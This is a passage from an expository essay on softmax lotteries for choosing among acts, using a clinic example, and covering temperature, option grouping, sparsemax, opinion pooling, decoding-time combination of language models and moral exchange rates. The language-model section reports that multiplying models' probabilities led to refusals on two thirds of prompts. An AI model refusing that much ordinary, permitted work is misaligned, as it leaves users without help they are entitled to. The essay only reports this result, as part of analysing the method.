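| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 0.27 |

The last column comes from setting N·exp(−D/T) equal to 1/99 and solving for T, which gives T = D/ln(99N). Because T depends on N only through a logarithm, going from a thousand bad acts to a million requires lowering the temperature by only a little over a third. Still, any fixed temperature fails once there are enough acts. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any scores that stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by δ, no item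 among n can have a probability above exp(δ/T)/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

They study attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses softmax to weight the parts of its input. In one experiment they trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but the weights moved towards equality as they kept doubling the size of the set. Their remedy, which they call ad hoc, is to adapt the temperature while the network runs. They also warn against setting the temperature to zero in a trained network, since the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. A clinic that lowers the temperature because it has many options likewise relies more on its scores being right.

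Adapting the temperature to the menu also changes the odds between the options already on it. If the clinic follows the formula in the table, T falls from 0.72 to 0.43 when the number of bad timetables grows from ten to a thousand, and the odds of B over A rise from about 4 to about 10. Neither B nor A has changed, and nobody wanted to do any of the added acts. Keeping T fixed preserves these odds, but then the bad acts get most of the probability if there are enough of them. The clinic can't avoid both effects just by choosing a temperature. The number of bad acts also depends partly on how they are described, so a temperature that depends on N brings back the problem of duplicates.

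### Choosing a group before choosing an act

People are more likely to decide first whether to move any appointments, and then which ones, since they rarely compare a thousand acts one by one. Whether deciding in two steps changes the probabilities depends on how the agent scores a group of acts.

Put A and B in a group called "move some appointments" and leave C on its own. To get the same result as the one-stage rule, the clinic has to score each group by its log-sum-exp, which is what the name says, with the temperature put in:

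L(G) = T·ln(sum of exp(u(j)/T) over the acts j in G)

Softmax over the groups gives G a probability proportional to exp(L(G)/T), which equals the sum of exp(u(i)/T) over the options in G. Softmax within the group divides exp(u(i)/T) by the same sum. Multiplying the two probabilities cancels this sum and leaves the original formula.

At T = 1, the group of A and B has a value of 4.31 and C has a value of 3, so the clinic moves appointments with a probability of 78.8 per cent. B gets 73.1 per cent of that probability and A gets the rest, which gives 57.6 per cent for B and 21.2 per cent for A, as before. Luce's axiom guarantees that there is some way of valuing groups that leaves the probabilities of the individual options unchanged.

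The average is a more obvious way to score a group, and it gives different probabilities:

| How the clinic scores a group | Value of {A, B} | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.31 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Average score | 3.5 | 16.7% | 45.5% | 37.8% |
| Best score | 4 | 19.7% | 53.4% | 26.9% |

Scoring a group by its average makes B less likely to be chosen when the group also contains low-scoring acts. If the staff add to the group a third act that nobody would ever do, with a score of −5, the group's average falls to 0.67 and its probability to 9 per cent, while its log-sum-exp hardly changes.

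But log-sum-exp has the opposite fault, because it favors large groups. A group of k acts that each score u has a value of u + T·ln(k), which again includes the bonus for duplicates. Pitis interprets the excess of a menu's log-sum-exp over the average score of its lottery as an option premium, the worth of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. This interpretation rests on an axiom that ties an act's probability to the value the menu loses when the act is removed, which Pitis acknowledges is a strong assumption. He treats whether an agent should value its own ability to choose as a design decision. If a point is a healthy year, the formula implies at T = 1 that ten equally good ways of notifying patients are worth 2.3 healthy years more than one way. That is hard to believe, even though options surely have value in some moral cases.

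Replacing the sum inside the logarithm with a mean removes the size bonus. Pitis mentions this log-mean-exp, calling it mellowmax. A group of identical copies then gets the same score as one copy. But if the group contains acts of different quality, the worse ones lower its score, as they do with the average. The group of A and B would score 3.62, and C's probability would rise from 21 to 35 per cent.

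### Groups with their own temperatures

Economists usually handle similar options with the nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden described in 1978 in work on where people choose to live. It keeps the log-sum-exp (economists call the logarithmic term the "inclusive value") but uses a lower temperature within each group, or nest, than between nests, so similar acts compete mostly with each other. If the two temperatures are equal, the model reduces to ordinary softmax.

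Suppose the two versions of A form a nest, and the temperature between nests is 1. The nest's value is 3 plus the inner temperature times ln(2), so the bonus shrinks with the inner temperature:

| Temperature within the nest | Total probability of A |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.0% |
| 0.5 | 27.6% |
| 0.1 | 22.4% |
| Approaching 0 | 21.2% |

For exact copies, an inner temperature close to zero is clearly right, because nothing is lost by breaking ties at random between equally good acts. For acts that are merely similar, the clinic needs an intermediate inner temperature, and it now has to justify several temperatures instead of one.

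Nested logit also requires a decision about which options to group together. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) points out that the model treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between. Option B moves some appointments and keeps most, so it resembles both A and C. With an inner temperature of 0.5 and an outer temperature of 1, putting B in a nest with A gives A a probability of 9 per cent and C 26 per cent. Putting B with C swaps those two figures, and B gets 65 per cent either way. The grouping, which the scores don't settle, therefore determines which of the two extreme options the clinic chooses nearly three times as often as the other.

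Bobu and colleagues avoid sorting options into sharp groups. They measure how close each option is to every other and divide the exponential of its score by the density of options around it, so an option with many near neighbors gets less weight. In their experiment, this method predicted 47.5 per cent for the left route, which was closer than softmax's prediction to the observed 41 per cent. The measure of closeness has its own parameter, the bandwidth, which sets how far apart two options must be to count as different. Bobu and colleagues estimate the bandwidth from a sample of the available routes. A clinic that used the method would need a distance between acts as well as a score for each, and the distance, like the score, has a unit.

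### Ruling acts out before the draw

Much of the trouble with long menus arises because softmax gives every act with a finite score some chance. An obvious response is to exclude impermissible acts first and randomise only over the rest. Programmers can do this simply by giving an excluded item a score of minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. Language models already use this method to stop a word from attending to later words. Removing an act that had probability p multiplies all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − p), so the odds among the remaining acts don't change. If the clinic excludes the thousand bad timetables, A, B and C return to 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2 per cent.

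Excluding impermissible acts before applying softmax also answers the earlier complaint that softmax sometimes selects an entirely wrong act. How well this works depends on where the list of impermissible acts comes from. If the clinic excludes treatment without consent because the law forbids it, the exclusion doesn't depend on the scores or their unit. But such a filter leaves in every permissible but pointless act. A thousand lawful reshuffles that gain no healthy time and break every promise at issue would each score 0, and at T = 1 they would together get 91 per cent of the probability, while B would get 5 per cent.

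To remove those as well, the clinic needs a cut-off on the scores, and this has to be a number on some scale. There are several ways to set one:

- A fixed level, such as "at least 2 points". This depends on the zero of the scale, which softmax alone does not. If the staff add 10 to every score, the pointless reshuffles pass.
- A distance from the best act, such as "within 1.5 points". Adding 10 makes no difference here, but doubling every score excludes A and C unless the staff double the 1.5 as well.
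- A fraction of the best score, such as "at least 70 per cent". This is independent of the unit. A and C pass at 75 per cent, but if the staff subtract 2 from every score, they fall to 50 per cent and fail.

A cut-off also makes the probabilities jump. Under a rule that requires at least 3 points, A has a 21 per cent chance with a score of 3 and none with a score of 2.99. Such a jump may be desirable for a prohibition on grave wrongs, but it is less attractive when the scores are rough estimates of healthy years.

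Some rules produce their own cut-off. Sparsemax divides the scores by T, subtracts the same amount from each and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. With the clinic's three acts and T = 2, the scores become 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and subtracting 1.33 gives probabilities of 16.7, 66.7 and 16.7 per cent. The thousand bad timetables would score −0.5 after division, well below the cut-off, so they would get zero probability however many there were, which makes sparsemax clearly better than softmax when there are many bad acts.

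Sparsemax's cut-off is still measured in the same units as the scores. Between two acts, the worse one gets zero probability once it trails by T or more. B leads A and C by one point, so at T = 1 sparsemax chooses B every time. At T = 2 the clinic chooses A or C a third of the time in total, but doubling all the scores reduces that to zero. Under softmax, the same doubling would make A and C less likely without excluding them.

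The cut-off also depends on the menu. At T = 2, an act with a score of 2.2 has a 5 per cent chance against B alone, but none once A and C are available. This violates Luce's axiom, under which an act with some chance against each alternative separately has some chance on every menu. The odds between acts above the cut-off change too. B is three times as likely as A when they are the only two acts, and four times as likely when C is added. Pitis measured such changes by fixing the scores of two options and drawing those of the others at random 500 times. Within a family of rules that includes both softmax and sparsemax, only softmax kept the odds constant. He values constant odds because they let a designer add or remove actions without recalibrating the rest.

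Sparsemax doesn't solve the problem of duplicates either. Adding a second description of A at T = 2 raises A's total probability from 16.7 to 25 per cent. The effect is limited because sparsemax fixes the difference between the probabilities of any two acts it keeps, whereas softmax fixes their ratio. At T = 2, B stays 50 percentage points ahead of each version of A, so even a thousand versions cannot push B below 50 per cent. At T = 5, B's lead is only 20 points.

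## Combining objectives before or after exponentiating

So far the clinic has added each act's two scores and then exponentiated the totals. It could instead apply softmax to each objective separately and then average the two lotteries. With equal weights and T = 1, the compromise B is either the most likely act or the least likely, depending on which method the clinic uses.

| Lottery at T = 1 | A | B | C |
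| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax on welfare alone | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Softmax on promise-keeping alone | 3.5% | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Add the scores, then softmax | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Softmax on each, then average | 37.0% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Averaging the two lotteries can't give an option a probability above the larger of its two values. B has 25.9 per cent in both lotteries, so it ends with 25.9 per cent. Adding the scores first favours B, which does fairly well on both objectives, because its total is a point higher than A's or C's.

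In this example, adding first also serves both objectives better, yielding about 1.79 on each per decision, against 1.63 for averaging (doing B every day yields 2). But if B scored only 1 on each objective, averaging would yield slightly more, 1.44 against 1.42. The contrast also depends on the temperature, because above about T = 2.1 B becomes the most likely act under averaging too, though only by a little. At T = 5, B has a probability of 34.6 per cent and the other two acts have 32.7 per cent each.

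### Restating welfare in months

The two procedures differ more when the unit of one objective changes but everything else, including the temperature's numerical value (T = 1), stays the same.

| Unit of welfare | Add first: A, B, C | Average: A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decades | 4.4%, 29.6%, 65.9% | 20.7%, 30.1%, 49.3% |
| Years | 21.2%, 57.6%, 21.2% | 37.0%, 25.9%, 37.0% |
| Months | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0 | 51.8%, 13.0%, 35.3% |

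In months, the totals for A, B and C are 36, 26 and 3. A leads B by ten points, and promise-keeping has practically no effect on the result. Under averaging, the welfare lottery is also almost certain to pick A, but it makes up only half of the final lottery. The other half comes from promise-keeping, which gives C a probability of 70.5 per cent, or 35.3 per cent overall.

When lotteries are averaged, an objective with weight w adds w times a probability to each act's overall probability, so it can add at most w. Whatever the unit for welfare, A's probability stays between 18.4 per cent (the limit in which the welfare lottery gives all three acts equal probability) and 51.8 per cent. If the objectives are added before exponentiating, the choice of unit can put A's probability anywhere from 3.5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

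This cap protects the clinic from a careless change of unit, but it also limits the clinic's response when the stakes really are larger. Suppose the gains really were twelve times larger, at 36, 24 and 0 healthy years. The numbers would be the same as in the months row, so the averaging clinic would still do C on more than a third of days, giving up 36 healthy years each time to keep the appointments. A clinic that added first would respond to the larger stakes by doing A. Each formula gives the same result whether the unit or the actual gains changed, so the clinic has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

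If the lotteries are averaged, stating the welfare temperature as one healthy year instead of a bare 1 removes the first risk, and the promise lottery keeps its own temperature of one point. Adding the objectives before exponentiating also requires a common unit for years and promise points, which may not exist.

### Multiplying two lotteries

Adding scores before exponentiating is the same as multiplying the separate lotteries. Write P1 and P2 for the lotteries from welfare and promise-keeping, and Z1 and Z2 for their sums of exponentials. Then

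exp((u1(i) + u2(i))/T) = exp(u1(i)/T) · exp(u2(i)/T) = Z1 · Z2 · P1(i) · P2(i)

Z1 and Z2 are the same for every act, so they cancel:

P(i) = P1(i)·P2(i) / (sum of P1(j)·P2(j) over the menu)

For the clinic the products are 0.025 for A, 0.067 for B and 0.025 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.117, gives 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2 per cent again.

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes the two operations as ways of sampling. Averaging the lotteries is equivalent to picking one at random and drawing from it. Multiplying them is equivalent to drawing from all of them at once and accepting the result only if every draw matches. Draws from the clinic's two lotteries would match in about 12 per cent of rounds, and 58 per cent of those matches would be on B.

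Statisticians call the average a linear pool and the product, usually with each factor raised to a weight, a logarithmic or geometric pool. Machine-learning researchers call the product a product of experts. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the average to a logical OR and the product to a logical AND. An act does well in the average if either lottery makes it likely, but it does well in the product only if neither makes it very unlikely, so a probability near zero is almost a veto. In the months row, the welfare lottery gives B a probability of about six in a million, and no plausible promise-keeping score could make B likely in the product.

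They also report an older result that each pool minimises an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the separate lotteries and the pooled one. This divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and its value depends on which distribution stands in for which. The linear pool minimises the average in the direction that heavily penalises a pooled lottery for neglecting acts that one of the separate lotteries often picks. The geometric pool minimises it in the other direction, which heavily penalises the pooled lottery for often picking acts that one of the separate lotteries hardly ever picks. For a clinic, the choice is partly between always leaving a real chance of picking each objective's favourite act and avoiding acts that an objective strongly disfavours.

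Intermediate rules raise the separate probabilities to a power r, average them, take the r-th root and rescale the results to add up to 1. They give the linear pool at r = 1 and approach the geometric pool as r goes to 0. At r = 0.5 the clinic's three acts have nearly equal probabilities of 33.5, 33.0 and 33.5 per cent. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that only values of r from 0 to 1 guarantee every act a pooled probability at least as high as the geometric mean of its separate probabilities. This matters to them because a group of predictive models then never does worse than its average member, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The clinic has no outcome to predict, so for it the result only sets a minimum for each act's probability, which is 15.7 per cent for A.

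### Why weights and temperature cannot be chosen separately

The clinic may want one objective to count for more. If it adds first, it multiplies the welfare scores by a weight w1 and the promise scores by w2, which makes P(i) proportional to

exp((w1/T)·u1(i) + (w2/T)·u2(i))

The weights and the temperature appear only in the ratios w1/T and w2/T, so weights of 1 and 1 at temperature 1 give the same lottery as weights of 5 and 5 at temperature 5. This extends Franke and Degen's result that dividing their parameter by a constant cancels a rescaling of the scores. *DeRaDiff* (2026) uses the same form for image-generating models. The exponent in its ideal model for several rewards has a single parameter dividing the weighted sum, and the weights can be any real numbers.

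"Equal weights at T = 1" is therefore ambiguous. Weights of 1 each give the 21.2, 57.6 and 21.2 per cent used so far, while weights of one half each give 27.4, 45.2 and 27.4 per cent, the same as weights of 1 at T = 2.

Changing one weight also changes how decisive the clinic is. Suppose the staff double the weight of welfare from 1 to 2 because they think it matters more. The totals become 6, 6 and 3, and C's probability falls from 21.2 to 2.4 per cent. If they had kept the sum of the weights at 2, using 4/3 and 2/3, C's probability would have fallen only to 6.3 per cent. The rest of the drop comes from an unintended reduction in temperature, since weights of 2 and 1 at T = 1 are equivalent to weights of 4/3 and 2/3 at T = 2/3.

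The usual remedy is to require that the weights add up to 1, so that their ratio expresses relative importance and T alone sets the amount of randomness. This separation holds only relative to a chosen unit for each objective. The clinic's original lottery corresponds to weights of ½ and ½ with T = 0.5. If the staff restate welfare in months and want the same lottery, the welfare weight must shrink to a twelfth of the promise weight. The weights are then 1/13 and 12/13, and the matching temperature is 12/13, or about 0.92. The temperature has nearly doubled, although the probability of each act is unchanged.

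Averaging makes it easier to keep the weights separate from the temperatures. Each objective has a temperature in its own unit, while the weights are shares of the final lottery, so they have no unit and must add up to 1. Changing the weights from ½ and ½ to ⅔ and ⅓ raises A's probability from 37.0 to 48.2 per cent and lowers C's from 37.0 to 25.9, while B's stays the same. Lowering one objective's temperature concentrates its own lottery on the act it ranks highest without giving it a larger share. As all the temperatures approach zero, averaging becomes the random-dictator rule, which draws an objective by weight and selects the act it ranks highest. A forum post, *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, proposes the same rule for whole moral theories. The weights are exchange rates between years and promise points when the objectives are added first, but under averaging they are the probabilities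 that each objective's lottery determines the act.

### What the theorems on pooling prove

Statisticians and philosophers have studied these rules for a related problem, combining several people's probabilities for the same facts into one set. Genest and Zidek (1986) wrote the classic survey, *Combining Probability Distributions*. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) set out what characterises each rule.

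Linear pooling takes a weighted average of individual probabilities, with fixed weights. When there are more than two possibilities, it is the only kind of rule that satisfies both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence. Unanimity preservation requires that if everybody holds the same probabilities, the group adopts them. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the individual probabilities for that event.

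The clinic moves some appointments if it does either A or B. The probability of this event is 96.5 per cent in the welfare lottery and 29.5 per cent in the promise lottery. The average is 63.0 per cent, however each lottery's probability is divided between A and B. If the lotteries are multiplied instead, the result depends on that division. Dietrich and List note that eventwise independence prevents an agenda setter from changing the group's probability for one event by adding others to the list. In the clinic's case this protects only the averaging step, because the separate lotteries still come from softmax and still change when somebody lists A twice.

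Geometric pooling satisfies a different condition, external Bayesianity. This requires that when everyone receives the same new information, updating their probabilities before pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Ruling out an act, for example because the law now forbids it, is an extreme case of such an update.

| When the clinic drops A | Add first: B, C | Average: B, C |
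| --- | --- | --- |
| After combining the objectives | 73.1%, 26.9% | 41.2%, 58.8% |
| Before combining them | 73.1%, 26.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |

Adding the objectives before exponentiating gives B and C the same probabilities whether the clinic drops A before or after applying the softmax. Averaging the separate softmaxes makes C more likely than B if the clinic drops A afterwards, but less likely if it drops A first. The welfare softmax puts most of its probability on A. Dropping A afterwards removes that probability from the average, so promise-keeping dominates what is left, whereas dropping A first moves it mainly to B. A clinic that averages should therefore remove forbidden acts first, or an objective loses most of its weight whenever the law forbids the option it ranks highest. The odds of B over C are also 0.70 on the full menu and 1.35 on the reduced one, so averaging violates independence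 from other options even though each separate softmax satisfies it.

Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that add up to 1 is the only externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions needed to single out this rule as technical and arguably not compelling in themselves. Without those conditions, rules whose weights vary with the opinions are also externally Bayesian.

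The clinic's addition, with a weight of 1 on each objective, corresponds to what Dietrich and List call multiplicative pooling, not geometric pooling, and it violates unanimity preservation. If the promise column were identical to the welfare column, each separate lottery would give A 70.5 per cent, but the product would give it 87.9 per cent, the same as halving the temperature. C would fall from 3.5 per cent in each lottery to 0.2 per cent in the product, so Razafindralambo and colleagues' floor doesn't hold either.

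For experts, whether this is a fault depends on their evidence. Dietrich and List argue that geometric pooling suits people who interpret the same information differently, and that multiplicative pooling suits people with separate private information, because several independent reasons to believe something should make the group more confident than any one member. A similar distinction seems right for objectives. If an act does well on welfare and also keeps a promise, those are two reasons to do it, and together they should make a stronger case than either does alone. But if the first column counts healthy years and the second counts symptom-free years, the two largely record the same thing, and adding them counts it twice. Weights that sum to 1 prevent the double counting but also understate the case when the reasons are distinct.

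These results about beliefs apply to choices only by analogy, because an expert's probabilities are estimates about a fact and the clinic's promise lottery isn't evidence about anything. Dietrich and List say that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of everyone's opinions, but not epistemically, and that the two multiplying rules can be justified epistemically. The procedural case for averaging will appeal to someone who thinks each objective deserves a share of the decisions, but someone who thinks the objectives contribute to a single verdict about each act has more reason to add, provided the common unit exists. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) conclude that no pooling strategy works for every occasion.

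One result does favor lotteries as such. In a more general treatment, Dietrich and List show that the kinds of conditions that lead to averaging when a group combines probabilities lead to dictatorship, where one member decides everything, when the group combines yes-or-no judgements or preference rankings. Probabilities can give each member some influence, which is roughly what Peterson wanted from his lottery. But this doesn't answer the earlier objection that a steady compromise can serve every objective better.

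### Combining language models while they generate text

Developers of language models often want a model's output to be helpful, honest and harmless at once, and want to change the balance without retraining. They can combine several models or scorers at decoding time, which is when the model picks its next words. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one model tuned for each objective. In the standard method, the tuning maximises a reward R minus a penalty for departing from an original reference model, and a parameter β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal result gives each output y a probability proportional to

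(reference model's probability of y) · exp(R(y)/β)

This is a softmax rule with temperature β, except that it starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of weighting all outputs equally.

Their method raises each tuned model's probabilities to the weight of its objective, multiplies the results across models, and takes the most probable next word. This amounts to adding the models' logits, the scores that go into the final softmax. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) explains, for a similar method, that a logit equals the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every candidate word, so the constants cancel and adding logits multiplies probabilities.

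Shi and colleagues use weights that add up to 1 and the same β for all the models. Each tuned model's probabilities include the reference model's probabilities as a factor, and weights that add up to 1 keep that factor to the first power in the product. Three models with a weight of 1 each would raise it to the third power. If the models had different values of β, each objective's influence would depend on its weight divided by its own β, so a model tuned with a small β would count for more than its stated weight.

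Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, encountered the unit problem with scores instead of whole models. Their system proposes seven continuations at each step, and three small add-on modules score them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training does not fix the unit of these scores. They prove that without normalisation, an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores (the standard deviation across the candidates). The harmlessness scores varied about six times as much as the honesty scores, so equal weights would give harmlessness 52 per cent of the influence, helpfulness 39 and honesty 9. By the same formula, the clinic's two objectives have equal influence only because their scores have the same spread. Counting welfare in months would give welfare 92 per cent of the influence.

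Their remedy is to normalise each objective's scores before combining them, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread within each batch of candidates. Removing this normalisation lowered a combined measure of quality, safety and honesty, as judged by another language model, from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell most, then quality, and safety hardly changed, as expected from the influence shares. This is decent evidence that unequal spreads do harm, but the test removed normalisation throughout the system, including at a later stage where it also mattered a great deal, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from combining unnormalised scores.

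Equal influence also gave little control over the results. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 of two mixed settings. The correlation between an objective's weight and the result on that objective was weak (0.21) and not statistically significant.

The evidence on multiplying whole models is mixed. Shi and colleagues report that multiplication gave 12.8 per cent more reward than averaging the models' parameters when three objectives were weighted equally. Karmakar and colleagues tested both methods with other models and another judge and found the opposite order, with multiplication scoring 0.474 on their combined measure and parameter averaging 0.708. Multiplication scored highest on safety but led to refusals on two thirds of the prompts. It avoids responses to which any one model gives a low probability, which might explain the refusals,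 though the experiment didn't test this. In the study of vocabulary reduction, which tried both pools on groups of language models, some simple methods for matching the models' vocabularies worked well with averaging but failed badly in some cases with multiplication.

If the clinic divided each column by its spread and added the columns before exponentiating, the probabilities at T = 1 would be about 23.6, 52.7 and 23.6 per cent, whether welfare was measured in months or years. But, as with scaling the scores to each day's menu, the probabilities would also be the same if the acts gained healthy days instead of years. Welfare would then count for just as much against the same promises, even though the acts would gain much less of it.

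## Whether conflicting objectives share a unit

Dividing each column by its spread lets the clinic add healthy years to promise points, but it doesn't reveal how many healthy years a kept promise is worth. If a true exchange rate exists, the clinic should use that instead. Suppose one point of promise-keeping is worth r healthy years. Measured in healthy years, the totals of A, B and C are then 3, 2 + 2r and 3r. With a temperature of one healthy year, the probabilities depend on r as follows:

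| r | Totals of A, B, C | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3, 3, 1.5 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3, 4, 3 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| 2 | 3, 6, 6 | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

B has the highest total, or ties for it, at every exchange rate r from a half to two, so a clinic that always chooses the best act needs only a rough estimate of r. Under softmax, every revision of r changes the probabilities of the acts, so randomising requires a more precise estimate than maximising.

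### Asking people to trade one objective against another

One way to estimate an exchange rate is to collect moral judgements about trade-offs and find the rate that fits them. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, did this with a dilemma about a war. One country is certain to win, and it can shorten the war by bombing the other country's civilians. In one version, six million soldiers die if it never bombs, and four million civilians die if it bombs until the enemy surrenders. Between these extremes, every four civilian deaths save about six soldiers. Subjects chose the outcome they felt was morally right.

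In each of two rounds, the 1,745 subjects, all U.S. adults, worked through 21 versions in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Most dilemmas in moral psychology, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley, allow only two extreme answers. In this study, 71 per cent of the subjects chose a compromise at least once, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

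The researchers then tested whether each subject's answers were consistent with one another, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference from economics. A subject violates the axiom if some of her choices imply that outcome x is more right than outcome y, while others imply, perhaps through a chain of comparisons, that y is at least as right as x. Random answers to the 21 versions produce a median of 61 violations. Simulated agents whose answers matched the subjects' on average, but were drawn independently, produced a median of 45. Among the subjects who compromised, the median was zero.

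Guzmán and colleagues take this as evidence that the mind has a system for weighing moral values, which builds a "rightness function" for each situation and picks the available outcome that maximises it. They were arguing against Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm issues a prohibition on harming bystanders that nothing can outweigh, while slower reasoning counts lives. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that it still does not explain why people who compromise do so consistently. They seem to be right on the narrower point that a duty and a benefit can conflict and still be traded off, since many people do weigh a prohibition on killing civilians against lives saved.

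The study also estimated the exchange rate. The function that best fitted the subjects' average answers is close to

rightness = √(α·c) + √((1 − α)·s)

where c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and α is the weight of civilians. From α one can work out how many soldiers' lives are worth one civilian's life when equal numbers of each survive:

| Description of the war | Weight of civilians (α) | Soldiers' lives per civilian life |
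| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians supported it | 0.49 | about 1 |
| Civilians opposed it, soldiers were conscripts | 0.61 | about 1.25 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | about 2 |

The rate also depends on how many of each group survive. If four times as many soldiers as civilians survive, a civilian life is worth twice as many soldiers' lives as it is when equal numbers survive, so no constant r fits these judgements. When the clinic adds its two columns, it assumes that the last promise it keeps is worth as many healthy years as the first. People would reject that assumption if they judged promises the way these subjects judged lives.

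### What consistency leaves open

Consistent choices reveal only the order of the options, but softmax probabilities also depend on the size of the differences between their scores. Suppose the clinic's manager judges consistently, and the totals 3, 4 and 3 reproduce her choices. The squares and square roots of these totals reproduce the same choices on every menu. At T = 1, however, softmax gives B a probability of 57.6 per cent from the totals, 99.8 per cent from the squares and 39.5 per cent from the square roots. If the manager also accepts that the objectives simply add up, her trade-offs rule out the squares and square roots and determine an exchange rate between the objectives. Additivity is an extra assumption about how reasons combine, and the consistency test doesn't check it.

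A subject can also be consistent without weighing anything. Someone who always spared half the civilians and half the soldiers would satisfy the axiom (apart from rounding), because those choices maximise the product of the two numbers. She wouldn't need to remember her earlier answers or have any view about what a civilian's life is worth. The subjects did not follow this rule on average, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But the possibility of such a rule weakens the paper's argument that only a system built for weighing values could produce consistent compromises.

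In the study, 367 subjects gave the same extreme answer every time, which is compatible with quite different exchange rates, and even with none. Those who always spared the civilians may think that nothing could justify bombing them, or they may value a civilian's life at more than seven soldiers' lives, the highest ratio the study offered. In a softmax rule, a rate of eight soldiers per civilian gives a finite score to exponentiate, whereas an absolute prohibition belongs among the rules that exclude acts before the random draw.

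Comparison was easier in the experiment than it is in the clinic, because both of the experiment's objectives counted lives, while healthy years and kept promises have no common measure to start from. The way the clinic elicits the manager's judgements may also matter. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgements can fully reverse from one task to another, and supports the view that people at least sometimes construct them on the spot to suit the task. The 21 versions of the war dilemma all used the same task, so their consistent answers do not rule this out. If the manager gives one rate when she chooses between timetables and another when she rates them one at a time, the clinic has two values of r and no further judgement to decide between them.

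None of this rules out a correct rate. But even perfect consistency would show only that a person has a rate, and two consistent people can have different rates.

### Making a unit out of the scores

If nobody can find an exchange rate, the clinic can make one from the scores themselves. Philosophers have worked out how to do this for moral uncertainty, where an agent is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to weigh the theories by her confidence in each. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, for example, also lack a common unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) compare ways of rescaling the theories' scores so that some statistical property is equal for all of them. They add more speculatively in a footnote that the same methods could combine incommensurable goods, as when a government weighs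 a development programme's effects on wellbeing and the environment.

Range normalisation works like Helzner's scale for utility, with each objective's worst act at 0 and its best at 1:

r(i) = (u(i) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

Variance normalisation, which Karmakar and colleagues applied to each batch of candidates, gives every objective's scores a variance of 1:

z(i) = (u(i) − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u)

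Both formulas cancel any shift or rescaling of an objective's original scores, but the probabilities now depend on which acts supply the range or the variance. Suppose the staff include a fourth act, closing the clinic for a month, which would cost patients nine healthy years and break every appointment at issue. Nobody would do this, and the staff exclude it before the draw, but only after they have normalised the scores. At T = 1 the results are:

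| Method | Acts used to normalise | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | A, B, C | 29.4% | 41.1% | 29.4% |
| Range | A, B, C and closing | 20.4% | 36.5% | 43.1% |
| Variance | A, B, C | 23.6% | 52.7% | 23.6% |
| Variance | A, B, C and closing | 9.9% | 37.3% | 52.8% |

The possibility of closing widens the welfare range from 3 to 12 and leaves the promise range at 3. Each healthy year then counts for a quarter as much as before, and C overtakes B, the compromise. A clinic that always chose the highest-scoring act would also switch from B to C. The problem therefore arises in the scores and carries over to the probabilities when softmax is applied.

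Listing an act twice under different descriptions does not affect range normalisation, because the best and worst scores stay the same. It does change the mean and the standard deviation, so under variance normalisation listing A twice alters the exchange rate between years and promise points, even if the staff merge the two versions before the draw.

MacAskill and his co-authors call a method narrow if it normalises within each menu, as the clinic did. A broad method normalises across all the acts the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely it was, before she learned anything about the world, that she would face them. MacAskill and his co-authors prefer broad methods.

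Narrow methods, which rescale each objective's scores to the current menu, have two problems. The first is that they give every theory the same stake in every decision, though telling a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. This problem arose when the clinic scaled its scores to each day's menu. The second is that every narrow method can produce circular preferences. On a menu of two acts, range normalisation sets every objective's gap between them to 1, so the totals only count how many objectives favour each act. Suppose three objectives rank three acts, from best to worst, as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two of the three then favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X. Softmax at T = 1 chooses the favoured act in each pair 73 per cent of the time, and no single set of scores for the three acts could give those odds.

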